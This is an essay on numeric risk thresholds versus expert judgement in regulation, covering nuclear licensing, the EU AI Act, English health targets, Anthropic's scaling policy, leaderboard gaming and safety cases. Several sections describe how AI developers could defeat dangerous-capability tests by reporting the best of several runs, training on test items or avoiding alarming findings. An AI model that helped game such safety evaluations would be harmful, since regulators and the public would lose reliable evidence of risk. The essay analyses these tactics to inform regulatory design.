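The NRC has kept to its mixed approach in 2026. In March it presented Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors, after some commenters called earlier drafts too rigid. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the agency changed a proposal on health objectives. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, applicants propose their own risk metrics and performance objectives and must show how their design protects the public. This gives numbers a larger part in the safety case but lets applicants argue about which ones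 to use.

For radiation exposure, the NRC considered relying entirely on fixed dose limits, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls a "go/no-go" approach. It rejected the idea and kept its assumption that harm rises in proportion to dose. On that assumption, somebody just under a limit is barely safer than somebody just over it. But the existing dose limits remain in force, so the NRC still decides some questions by numbers alone.

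### "As far as possible" or as far as reasonable

EU lawmakers faced a related choice over high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. Article 9 of the AI Act obliges providers of these systems to manage risks. The Commission's 2021 draft required them to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argue that this requirement would have been unworkable and less trustworthy than balancing costs and benefits, even though it sounds safer.

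The evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers consider costs when reducing risk, and the revised guidance excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk, since a manufacturer can always add another safeguard. Some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. Manufacturers still had to decide when to stop adding safeguards, but outsiders could no longer see their reasons.

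In practice, showing that a device met the "state of the art" became evidence that its maker had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this phrase often means little more than what the industry normally does. Applying the same test to AI would let large technology companies and technical standards bodies decide how much risk the public bears.

They prefer reasonableness, which courts use to decide whether somebody has been negligent. It depends on how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what precautions cost, and how much the precautions would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Courts rarely put figures on all four, and mostly try to avoid an obvious mismatch between the risk and the effort to control it.

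Measures that reduce risk can also make a system less useful, which is easy to overlook. Guidance on medical devices gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which uses electric current in operations. Reducing its power too far would make it less dangerous but also ineffective. Similarly, an AI system that helps doctors decide which patients to treat first could be made so cautious that it stopped catching urgent cases. A standard of reasonableness can also be stricter than a requirement to reduce risk as far as possible, because a provider that has done everything possible should still not put a system into use if it remains too dangerous for the benefit it brings.

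The European Parliament moved towards this view in its 2023 amendments. It wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and it replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino supported the amendments but suggested ALARP as a possible compromise, because risk managers already understand that it favours precaution.

The final Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", without Parliament's "reasonably", but providers have to reduce risks only as far as is technically feasible. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had proposed limiting the article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information, and the Act adopts that limit.

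Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), interprets Article 9's requirement as a form of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which providers reduce risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate. This interpretation gives the article a clear stopping point, which it would otherwise lack. But Article 9 doesn't mention gross disproportion, so a court could read it more strictly and require a safeguard that is technically feasible but ruinously expensive. Teichmann also points out that the Act sets no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusions on privacy, so providers have to make the first judgement about what is acceptable.

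### What a judgement rules out

A decision-maker who may consider everything might be able to defend any decision. A company could dismiss a high risk estimate as too uncertain, then rely on a low one that is equally uncertain. Koessler and colleagues expect companies to weigh considerations unrelated to public safety, including whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google, which announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept to avoid falling behind OpenAI.

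Experience with medical devices suggests that a rigid rule doesn't remove this problem. Manufacturers hid their reasoning because the rule forbade them to consider costs that no business could ignore. If companies are allowed to weigh costs openly, a regulator can at least criticise their reasoning, though the criticism may not change anything.

The strength of the objection depends on what a particular form of judgement forbids. Under ALARP, a company can't reject a safeguard merely because it costs somewhat more than it is worth. It must show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so doubtful cases tend to end with more protection. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give a similar answer to critics who see reasonableness as a cover for personal preferences. They would give safety more weight than cost and resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution. They also want regulators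 and affected groups to help decide what is acceptable, since providers benefit from deciding that cheap safeguards are enough.

The method of Mougan and colleagues forbids less. It excludes tests that reveal too little about a risk and tests that a cheaper one can match. But each added dimension of effectiveness makes it harder for one test to beat another on all of them. With enough dimensions, almost any test is the best at something, so a regulator could find a reason to demand it. The method becomes a real constraint only if somebody decides beforehand which differences are too small to count. Even so, a company that objected to a test could ask a court to examine the regulator's reasons.

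A company that judges its own release usually faces no such challenge. If crossing a threshold only obliges managers to inform the board, they can still release the model once they have done so. Alternatively, crossing the threshold could stop the release until somebody outside the company agrees to it. The number would still not determine the final decision, but the company could no longer make that decision alone.

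## The argument that numeric targets encourage box-ticking

If a company may not release a model until it scores below a limit on a danger test, the company can make the model safer or lower the score some other way. Critics of numeric targets expect the second option to be easier in many cases. They call this box-ticking, but they use the term for several kinds of behaviour, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

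### Four ways to defeat a target

Tern, the invented model from earlier, scored 52 on a hacking test with a limit of 50, so it needed an independent security audit before release.

Tern's developer could have the audit done and learn nothing from it. It might hire an incurious auditor, show them only part of the system, and file the report without reading it. This is box-ticking in the strict sense, because the developer meets the requirement as written without serving its purpose.

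A developer can also shift effort to whatever the test measures. If no rule covers biology, the developer might take money from its biology safety team and spend it on making Tern worse at hacking. Tern's lower hacking score would reflect a real drop in its hacking ability, but Tern could still become more dangerous overall.

A less honest developer could run the test several times and report only the lowest score. Suppose that Tern's long-run average is 52 and that single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 3. One run then has about a 25% chance of scoring 50 or lower. The chance that the lowest score is 50 or lower rises to 77% with five runs and about 95% with ten, even though Tern's hacking ability has not changed.

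Lastly, people may avoid a finding because it would have unwelcome consequences. Testers who see Tern do something alarming can dismiss it as a fluke or decide against running a harder test. They can do this without faking anything, because everyone involved knows which interpretation of ambiguous evidence lets the release go ahead and can favour it.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

People usually sum up the problem as Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a wording generally credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim about monetary policy. British governments set targets for the money supply to control inflation, because the two had moved together in the past, and the relationship broke down. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote Goodhart's conclusion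 that a pattern in past data tends to "collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it to control something. By the same reasoning, a test score that has tracked danger so far could stop tracking it once release decisions depend on it, even if nobody cheats.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, for example, private contractors whose pay depended on how much pupils' test scores improved taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote counts, even though the census had few safeguards and the vote counts had elaborate ones. Campbell thought they were right, because so much more depended on the votes. He didn't want to give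 up measurement. He thought tests could be good indicators where teachers taught normally, and he urged researchers to study statistics that seemed to resist distortion, such as the cost-of-living index.

In *'Improving ratings'*, Strathern (1997) studied audits of British universities and wrote that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". Her complaint was about inspection in general, with or without numeric limits, so it doesn't imply that removing the numbers would help.

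### What happened to English health targets

From 2001, the British government gave each hospital organisation in England a yearly rating of zero to three stars, based largely on a few key targets. It soon extended the ratings to ambulance services. In the first year, twelve hospitals received no stars and six of their chief executives lost their jobs, according to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009).

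Ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Health inspectors later plotted how long the responses had taken. If the times were recorded accurately, the number of responses should fall unevenly as the times get longer. Some services had a spike at eight minutes and too few responses just after it. The inspectors used the pattern between seven and eight minutes to predict how many responses there should have been between eight and nine. In most of the suspicious cases, the recorded number was outside the predicted range. The inspectors concluded that about a third of the services had "corrected" their times. One service had a spike at every minute because its staff were rounding the times.

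One target required hospital staff to give emergency patients a bed within 12 hours. Bevan and Hood report that staff technically met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. A large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and the true figure was probably higher.

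Yet the targets also produced large improvements. Only 3 of 32 ambulance services met the eight-minute standard in 2000–01, but 26 of 31 met it four years later. Inspectors estimated that corrections added at most 6% to a service's performance, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same target without star ratings, and their services reached fewer than 60% of urgent calls within eight minutes. The English ratings included no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and only one service met that standard for those calls in any of the five years.

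The 6% estimate doesn't cover every kind of gaming. Services also decided which calls counted as most urgent, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms classified calls by whether an ambulance could arrive in time, although inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Bevan and Hamblin consider the loose definitions more troubling than the altered times. They also doubt that the faster responses saved as many lives as the government had promised.

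Surveys of emergency department patients provide another check. In 2004–05, hospitals reported treating 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they were treated within four hours, up from 69% two years earlier. Waits probably got shorter, but by less than the official figures suggest.

This record is evidence against the claim that numeric targets produce only box-ticking, because patients got faster ambulances even though gaming was common. AI regulators should expect a less favourable balance. An ambulance's arrival time is close to what a patient cares about, but a test score is a much less direct measure of the risk of an attack, so a developer has more room to improve the score without reducing the danger.

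### Karnofsky's account of Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These policies tie a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the drafting of its February 2026 policy, which dropped the company's implied commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. That month he published a defence of the change, which he had been advocating for about a year. He saw from inside the company how the old policy worked, but he also has an interest in showing that it worked badly.

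Karnofsky's main example of misplaced effort is security. The old policy required a certain level of protection for model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, which would slow down a thief copying a very large file. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees who already had access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard without the limits on data.

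Karnofsky's account of risk assessment is more worrying. Under the old policy, people understood that Anthropic would need protection against state-backed attackers once its models reached the next level of danger. He saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, so a finding that a model had reached that level would have greatly damaged the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, so his testimony is evidence of pressure, not of false findings. Outsiders would struggle to tell a distorted assessment from a sound one, since both can end in a well-argued low estimate.

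The pressure can have the most effect when the evidence is unclear, and it can stay unclear for a long time. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company chose caution in this case, but it could put the required safeguards in place without stopping work.

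A numeric limit on risk would create the same temptation. Suppose a company may release a model only if the expected harm is below $15 million a year. Its assessors expect 100 attempted attacks a year, each with a 2% chance of succeeding and causing $10 million in damage, which gives $20 million. If they lower each figure by a tenth, the total falls to $14.6 million and the model passes. Nobody could easily show that any one of the changes was unreasonable.

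Karnofsky also credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This required work from many teams with other priorities, and a public commitment helped to bring them together. He isn't sure it deserved so much effort, but he concludes that commitments work best when they are ambitious and achievable. He expects staff who consider a safeguard unreasonable to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

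Most of the old policy's requirements contained no numbers. His experience is therefore weaker evidence about numeric thresholds than about severe consequences that a company imposes on itself and that its own findings trigger. A supporter of strict limits could also reply that a pause was the right response if adequate safeguards were unachievable. Karnofsky objects that competitors would carry on, which is a reason against a company pausing alone. He allows that slowing down might be a good idea if everyone else did the same.

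### Picking the best score on a leaderboard

Public leaderboards provide evidence about measurements that developers shape, although developers there want high scores rather than low ones. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. Its operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an AI model of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). On their scale, an AI model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

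*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It also used samples of live contests to identify models that companies were testing privately under false names. Meta had 27 of these models on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. A provider could release its best version, and the scores of the others would never appear.

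Every score mixes real strength and luck, so the highest of several scores will on average be too high. How much too high is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they give the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. They also entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

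Eight of the thirteen researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes many of the findings. LMArena says that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary, that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, and that every provider may test several versions under a policy published in March 2024. In its own analysis, testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new users vote on the released model. LMArena also promised that if a provider tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

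The overlapping margins of error are a weak defence, because a provider that picks the best of several results is taking advantage of that noise. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed with the operators' first reply on social media, which didn't address whether providers could submit dozens of models and leave the low scores unpublished. The point about new votes is much stronger, because a leaderboard that keeps measuring a model after its release gradually corrects a lucky score. A danger test that a company runs only before release lacks this correction.

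Developers can also train a model for a particular test. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. On 500 questions from the site, the copies beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena objects that an AI judge picked the winners, so the results show little about how human users would vote. An exam is also an odd way to check whether a model has become better at conversation. But a regulator that saw one score double while another stayed flat would have good reason to ask what the developer had trained the model on.

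### Paperwork without numbers

Replacing numbers with general duties wouldn't necessarily reduce box-ticking. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in the 1990s that auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. If a law requires an AI company to "manage risk appropriately", an auditor who can't judge the risk can still check that the company has a policy, a committee and meeting minutes, all of which it can produce without making its model safer.

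Strathern (2000), in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, noticed something similar in British universities. Everybody knew that audits that seemed to test academics' performance really tested how amenable academics were to audit. The European medical-device rule that led some consultants to recommend a separate document for the economic analysis contained no figure either.

These examples are a good answer to the charge that numbers cause box-ticking in the strict sense, but not to the charge that companies shape their measurements, because a vague duty gives a company no score to shape. People can avoid an expensive finding under either a numeric rule or a vague one.

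### What better design can prevent

Supporters of numeric targets also argue that regulators can design them to be harder to game. The table shows which kinds of behaviour the main remedies address.

| Remedy | Letter without purpose | Effort moved to what is measured | Shaped measurement | Avoided finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several metrics | Little effect | Reduces it | Can expose it | No effect |
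| Undisclosed test items | Little effect | Only if the topics are secret too | Stops training on the items, but not picking the best run | No effect |
| Independent outside assessors | Reduces it | Can notice neglect | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Milder consequences | Reduces the motive | Reduces the motive | Reduces the motive | Reduces it most |

Using several metrics leaves fewer important things unmeasured and can reveal that someone has manipulated one of the figures. Bevan and Hamblin suggest recording how often ambulance crews restart a patient's heart. If response times improved but this figure didn't, inspectors would have a reason to look at how the service recorded its times. But the English ratings already used about 50 targets and indicators, and managers concentrated on the few that mattered most. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom in which neither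 a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent serious distortion when important parts of the work remain unmeasured.

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train a model on the answers. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. A regulator could publish its limit and the topics of its test while keeping the questions secret, so companies would still know the standard they had to meet. New questions would also have to differ from earlier ones. Users of Chatbot Arena can ask whatever they like, yet 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

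Keeping the questions secret also doesn't stop a company from repeating a test and reporting the best result, since it can do that without knowing the questions. Singh and colleagues propose to address this more directly by publishing every result and limiting how many versions a provider may test at once, for example to three. Hidden tests are also harder to trust, because outsiders who can't see the questions can't check whether the test is fair or whether a developer has had access to it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators that hide some or all of their methods.

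Of the first three remedies, only the use of outside assessors clearly addresses findings that people avoid making, because the person who interprets the evidence no longer bears the consequences of the conclusion. Outside assessors can also notice things that no statistic records, such as a trolley in a hallway. An outside evaluator uncovered the cheating in Texarkana, and an inspection led to the discovery of the altered ambulance times. Bevan and Hood want unannounced visits and systematic checks of the underlying data, which the English system lacked.

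They warn that the officials who supervised Soviet factories wanted the same impressive figures as the managers did, so they tolerated or even encouraged gaming. An assessor chosen and paid by an AI company may be similarly reluctant to find a problem. Karnofsky says that Anthropic has struggled to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. Many of its employees have social ties to people in AI safety, and they may also become major donors to the non-profits that could do the reviewing.

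Karnofsky's remedy is to make the consequences milder. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes reports on the risk of its models, and a bad finding doesn't automatically stop its work. He expects this to make honest reports easier to write. He also thinks the prospect of public embarrassment and poor performance reviews will keep staff working towards the company's goals.

In Britain, an ambulance target with severe consequences for missing it led to both cheating and faster ambulances, while the same target without those consequences achieved much less. Bevan and Hamblin argue that people are unlikely to take a system seriously if they have no reason to game it.

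They do provide some support for relying on embarrassment. In an experiment in Wisconsin, researchers publicised a ranking of some hospitals, gave others their results privately, and gave a third group no report. The hospitals in the public ranking made significantly greater efforts to improve, even though they neither gained nor lost patients because of it. Their managers were worried about the hospitals' reputations. But the researchers thought such a system had to rank organisations, reach a wide public, be easy to understand, and be updated with new results later. AI companies' risk reports don't yet allow such a ranking, because the companies define their limits in different ways, as Anterola and colleagues found.

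## The case for formal, auditable criteria

People can manipulate scores, which is a reason to be careful with numbers but not a reason to let officials or managers decide without explaining themselves. Some critics of numeric targets therefore still want auditable criteria. These are fixed in advance and applied on a written record, but they don't have to contain numbers.

### Formal and numeric are different properties

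The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An inspector can apply this rule without measuring anything, by asking whether a system infers emotions from biometric data, where it is used, and for what purpose. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, similarly redraws the Act's whole classification of AI systems as a series of yes-or-no questions that leads each system to one level of risk.

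A numeric judgement can also be informal. Suppose a manager tells the board that a model has "about a 2% chance" of causing serious harm and that this is too high. If nobody set a limit beforehand and the manager kept no record of how they estimated the 2%, an outsider can't check the estimate or the conclusion.

| | Numeric | Not numeric |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk | No inferring emotions from biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons |
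| **Informal** | A manager puts the risk at 2% and finds it too high, with no stated limit or method | A manager releases a model because it seems safe enough |

Applying formal criteria still takes judgement. Gil Gasiola points out that some exceptions to the Act's bans come from balancing competing interests, while others cover uses that pose no excessive risk. An employer might claim to measure stress in call-centre staff for safety reasons, and somebody would have to decide whether that was true. But the dispute would be about one stated question, and the employer would have to commit to an answer.

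### What EU judges require of experts

An important legal argument for formal procedures comes from a dispute over customs duty on a microscope. Between 1979 and 1981, the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese scanning electron microscope. Scientific instruments were exempt from duty unless a manufacturer in the European Community made an instrument of equivalent scientific value. German customs first admitted the microscope duty-free, then demanded 31,110 marks. In 1983 the Commission sided with customs because it considered a Philips microscope equivalent.

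In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the European Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision. The court accepted that the Commission needed discretion, because comparing microscopes involves complex technical evaluations. But it held that procedural rights matter even more when an institution has such discretion. The institution must examine all the relevant aspects carefully and impartially, let the person concerned state their views, and give adequate reasons. Otherwise a court can't check whether the institution had a proper basis for using its discretion.

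The Commission had failed on every count. It admitted that it always followed its group of experts because it had no other information about the instruments. Nothing showed that these experts knew the relevant sciences or had consulted anyone who did. The university knew best what its research required, but it had no opportunity to comment during the procedure. In its written reasons, the Commission merely repeated the wording of an earlier decision.

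Mougan and colleagues cite this judgment to support regulators' discretion over AI testing. They quote the paragraph that grants the discretion, but the next paragraph sets out the duties that come with it. Under those duties, an EU regulator that ordered an expensive hacking test would need advisers who understood hacking. It would also have to hear the developer's account of how the model works and who can use it, and then give written reasons specific to that model.

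The judgment supports a formal process more than it supports a numeric threshold. An official with discretion who looked only at a test score would struggle to show that they had examined all the relevant aspects of a case. Lawmakers can still set a general numeric rule that leaves officials no discretion.

These duties offer limited protection. The Court never decided whether the Philips microscope was as good as the Japanese one, and an authority can document a poor decision thoroughly. The ruling also came eight years after the Commission's decision, and an AI model would probably be obsolete by then. Companies that decide about their own releases have these duties only if a law or contract imposes them.

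### How much experts disagree

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with formal rules since the 1950s. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as whether a student would succeed or a parolee would reoffend. Each study compared professionals' judgement with a formula applied to the same kind of case. The formula did at least as well as the professionals in all but one study.

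In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the professionals. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the professionals in 6–16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. More experienced professionals had no clear advantage, and professionals did worse relative to the formulas when they also had information from interviews.

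When a formula and human judgement do equally well, the formula still has some advantages, because it is usually cheaper and always gives the same answer for the same facts. People are much less consistent. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an experiment at a large insurance company. Executives wrote realistic descriptions of cases, and the company's underwriters each set a premium independently. Claims adjusters likewise each estimated the value of claims.

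The researchers took pairs of employees who had judged the same case and divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two. If one underwriter asked for $9,500 and another for $16,700, the difference was $7,200 and the average $13,100, which gives 55%. The median was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. Executives had typically expected about 10%.

These errors don't cancel out for the insurer, which loses customers when a premium is too high and money when one is too low. A regulator with inconsistent assessors would have a similar problem, since an unnecessary audit of one model doesn't make up for a missing audit of another.

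### Does the evidence apply to AI?

A formula for AI catastrophes would lack the record of outcomes that was available for the formulas in Meehl's and Grove's studies. Parole boards, for example, find out within a few years who has reoffended, so statisticians can fit a formula to thousands of past cases and test it on new ones.

Suppose companies release 50 advanced models a year, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe. On average, there would be one catastrophe every twenty years, and the chance of ten years without any would be 61%. If the true risk were ten times lower, that chance would be 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate was right, and even weaker evidence about which features made a model dangerous.

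The evidence on accuracy gives very little reason to trust a formula about catastrophes. It applies much better to everyday uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or benefit claims, which produce many outcomes, including appeals and complaints, that can reveal mistakes.

The insurance experiment's method can be used in other fields because researchers can measure disagreement without knowing the right answer. A regulator could give the same test results and safety plan to ten assessors and ask each separately whether the safeguards were adequate. If the assessors split evenly, a developer's obligations would depend largely on which assessor received the file. AI assessors may well disagree more than underwriters do, since they judge newer risks and rarely find out that they were wrong.

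Consistency can also make judgements more accurate. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from a personality test whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He built a formula to imitate each psychologist's judgements. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, because they applied the same rule to every patient. An AI regulator could build a formula from its experts' judgements in the same way, without needing a record of past catastrophes.

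But an AI regulator could not test its formula for catastrophes against outcomes, as Goldberg could test his against the patients' diagnoses. If all of the regulator's experts underestimated a danger, the formula would underestimate it too, for every model. A panel whose members disagreed might at least include somebody who objected.

Even Meehl thought people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg. Testers who see a model do something alarming that the test doesn't measure are in a similar position. But people find reasons for exceptions too easily, especially when a release depends on one. A regulator could let assessors add precautions freely but require a written justification and a second signature to remove one.

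### Structured judgement without a score

Psychologists who assess whether a prisoner or patient may become violent have developed a compromise called structured professional judgement. One widely used method, the HCR-20, has ten risk factors about the person's history, five about their current condition and five about their future circumstances. The assessor rates each factor as present, partly present or absent, and considers how much it matters in this case. They then describe how violence might come about and judge whether the risk is low, moderate or high.

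The assessor doesn't reach this judgement by adding up the ratings, because somebody with few risk factors can still be dangerous if one of them is a specific threat to kill a neighbour. The fixed list means that every assessor considers the same twenty factors, and the written ratings let a reviewer see where two assessors disagreed.

This approach seems to work about as well as a formula. Yang, Wong and Coid (2010) compared nine tools for predicting violence, including the HCR-20 and some that rely on a score, and found them all moderately accurate, with little difference in accuracy. However, researchers often test the HCR-20 by adding up its ratings, so the comparison is better evidence for the list of factors than for the final judgement. Like the studies of formulas, it depends on frequent outcomes.

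A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. It gives assessors more freedom than a fixed list. British regulators require safety cases in several hazardous industries, including nuclear power and offshore oil.

The developer of Tern, the invented model that scored 52 on a hacking test, might write a safety case for offering it to forty vetted security firms. The main claim would be that this release won't give criminals significant help. It would rest on several smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

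- Tern can't carry out a whole attack without expert help. The evidence is the score of 52, the spread of 48 to 55 between runs, and the testers' notes.
- Only the forty firms can use it. The evidence is the vetting files and an outside attempt to break into the service.
- The developer would notice misuse and stop it quickly. The evidence is a drill in which staff posed as malicious customers.

The score is evidence for one claim and doesn't settle the case. If a reviewer finds that staff missed half of the simulated misuse, the developer has to improve its monitoring or show that the other safeguards are enough without it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that developers could make about an advanced AI model: that it is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that it is trustworthy despite its abilities,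 or that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

A safety case can also become box-ticking. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. But the people who prepared the Nimrod's case assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe, and treated the work as paperwork. An AI developer has a stronger motive to assume its model is safe, so somebody else should look for flaws in its safety case, as the evaluator METR has done with some of Anthropic's risk reports.

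*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a similar document, called a Validity Case, for AI systems that make claims about people. In its example, an employer uses software to predict how long applicants will stay in a job, takes a short predicted stay as a sign of laziness, and rejects the applicant. Even accurate predictions wouldn't measure diligence, because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions or for better offers.

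In a Validity Case, the employer would have to state the claim it relies on, give the evidence, and say where the claim stops applying. It would also specify what it would do if the evidence failed, such as using the software for fewer purposes, gathering more evidence, withdrawing the claim, or reconsidering the people it had rejected.

This affects the balancing step of the proportionality test. Mukundan and colleagues argue that a benefit should count only to the extent that evidence supports the inference behind it. If the employer defends an intrusive personality test on the grounds that it finds diligent staff, but can show only that it predicts how long staff stay, the claimed benefit loses its weight. They also suggest that when the evidence supports only a range of values, the regulator should ask whether the action would be justified across the whole range. The range then limits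 what the employer may do, even though nobody has set a pass mark.

### Canada's scoring tool

Canada's federal government combines a formal procedure with a decisive score. Departments that use software to make or support decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Up to 55 of those points come from questions about data and up to 52 from questions about the system's impact. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks.

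If the department gets less than 80% of the points for reducing risk, its risk score stays as it is. If it gets 80% or more, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

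Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for a housing benefit. The system's risk score is 90, or 53% of the maximum, and it has 61 of a possible 77 points for reducing risk. The deduction requires 80% of those points, or 61.6, so the system just misses it and is at Level III.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question on whether the department has engaged with groups in other sectors or jurisdictions. Suppose a "yes" is worth one point, and a department consults a tenants' association and changes its answer, bringing its total to 62 points. The tool would then reduce the system's risk score from 90 to 76.5, which is 45% of the maximum, and the system would drop to Level II.

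The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of amendments to the rules that go with the tool, would give the two levels these obligations:

| Obligation | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system can decide without direct human involvement | A person must decide |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department |
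| Staff training | How to use and explain the system | Also its technical aspects, repeated regularly |
| Notice to applicants | Plain-language notice | Also directs them to a published explanation |
| Outside review | At least one expert | At least one expert |

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a human decision and the deputy head's approval at Level III. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

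One conversation with a tenants' association could therefore mean that software, instead of a person, makes the final decision on thousands of applications. The conversation might have been useful, but it is unlikely to have made the system that much safer. Any fixed boundary can produce this result, but the deduction makes the problem worse because a department gains nothing from its first 61 points, the whole deduction from the next one, and nothing from the remaining 15. The deduction changes Level III to Level II for any risk score from 87 to 99.

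The deduction also lowers a system with a risk score of 48 from Level II to Level I, where the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* does not require an expert review.

The points are also interchangeable, so a department can make up for a missing privacy safeguard with more consultation. A stranger rule is that departments should choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk can lower the impact level. Some questions, such as whether the training data could lead to discrimination, do let departments answer "unsure" and ask them to explain.

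Much of the assessment converts judgements into points. Officials must rate the effect on people's rights as little, moderate, high or very high, and explain their choice. The tool then adds these points to those for data and software, which assumes that rights and technical details can be measured on one scale. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy's "weight formula" also assigns numbers to conflicts between rights.

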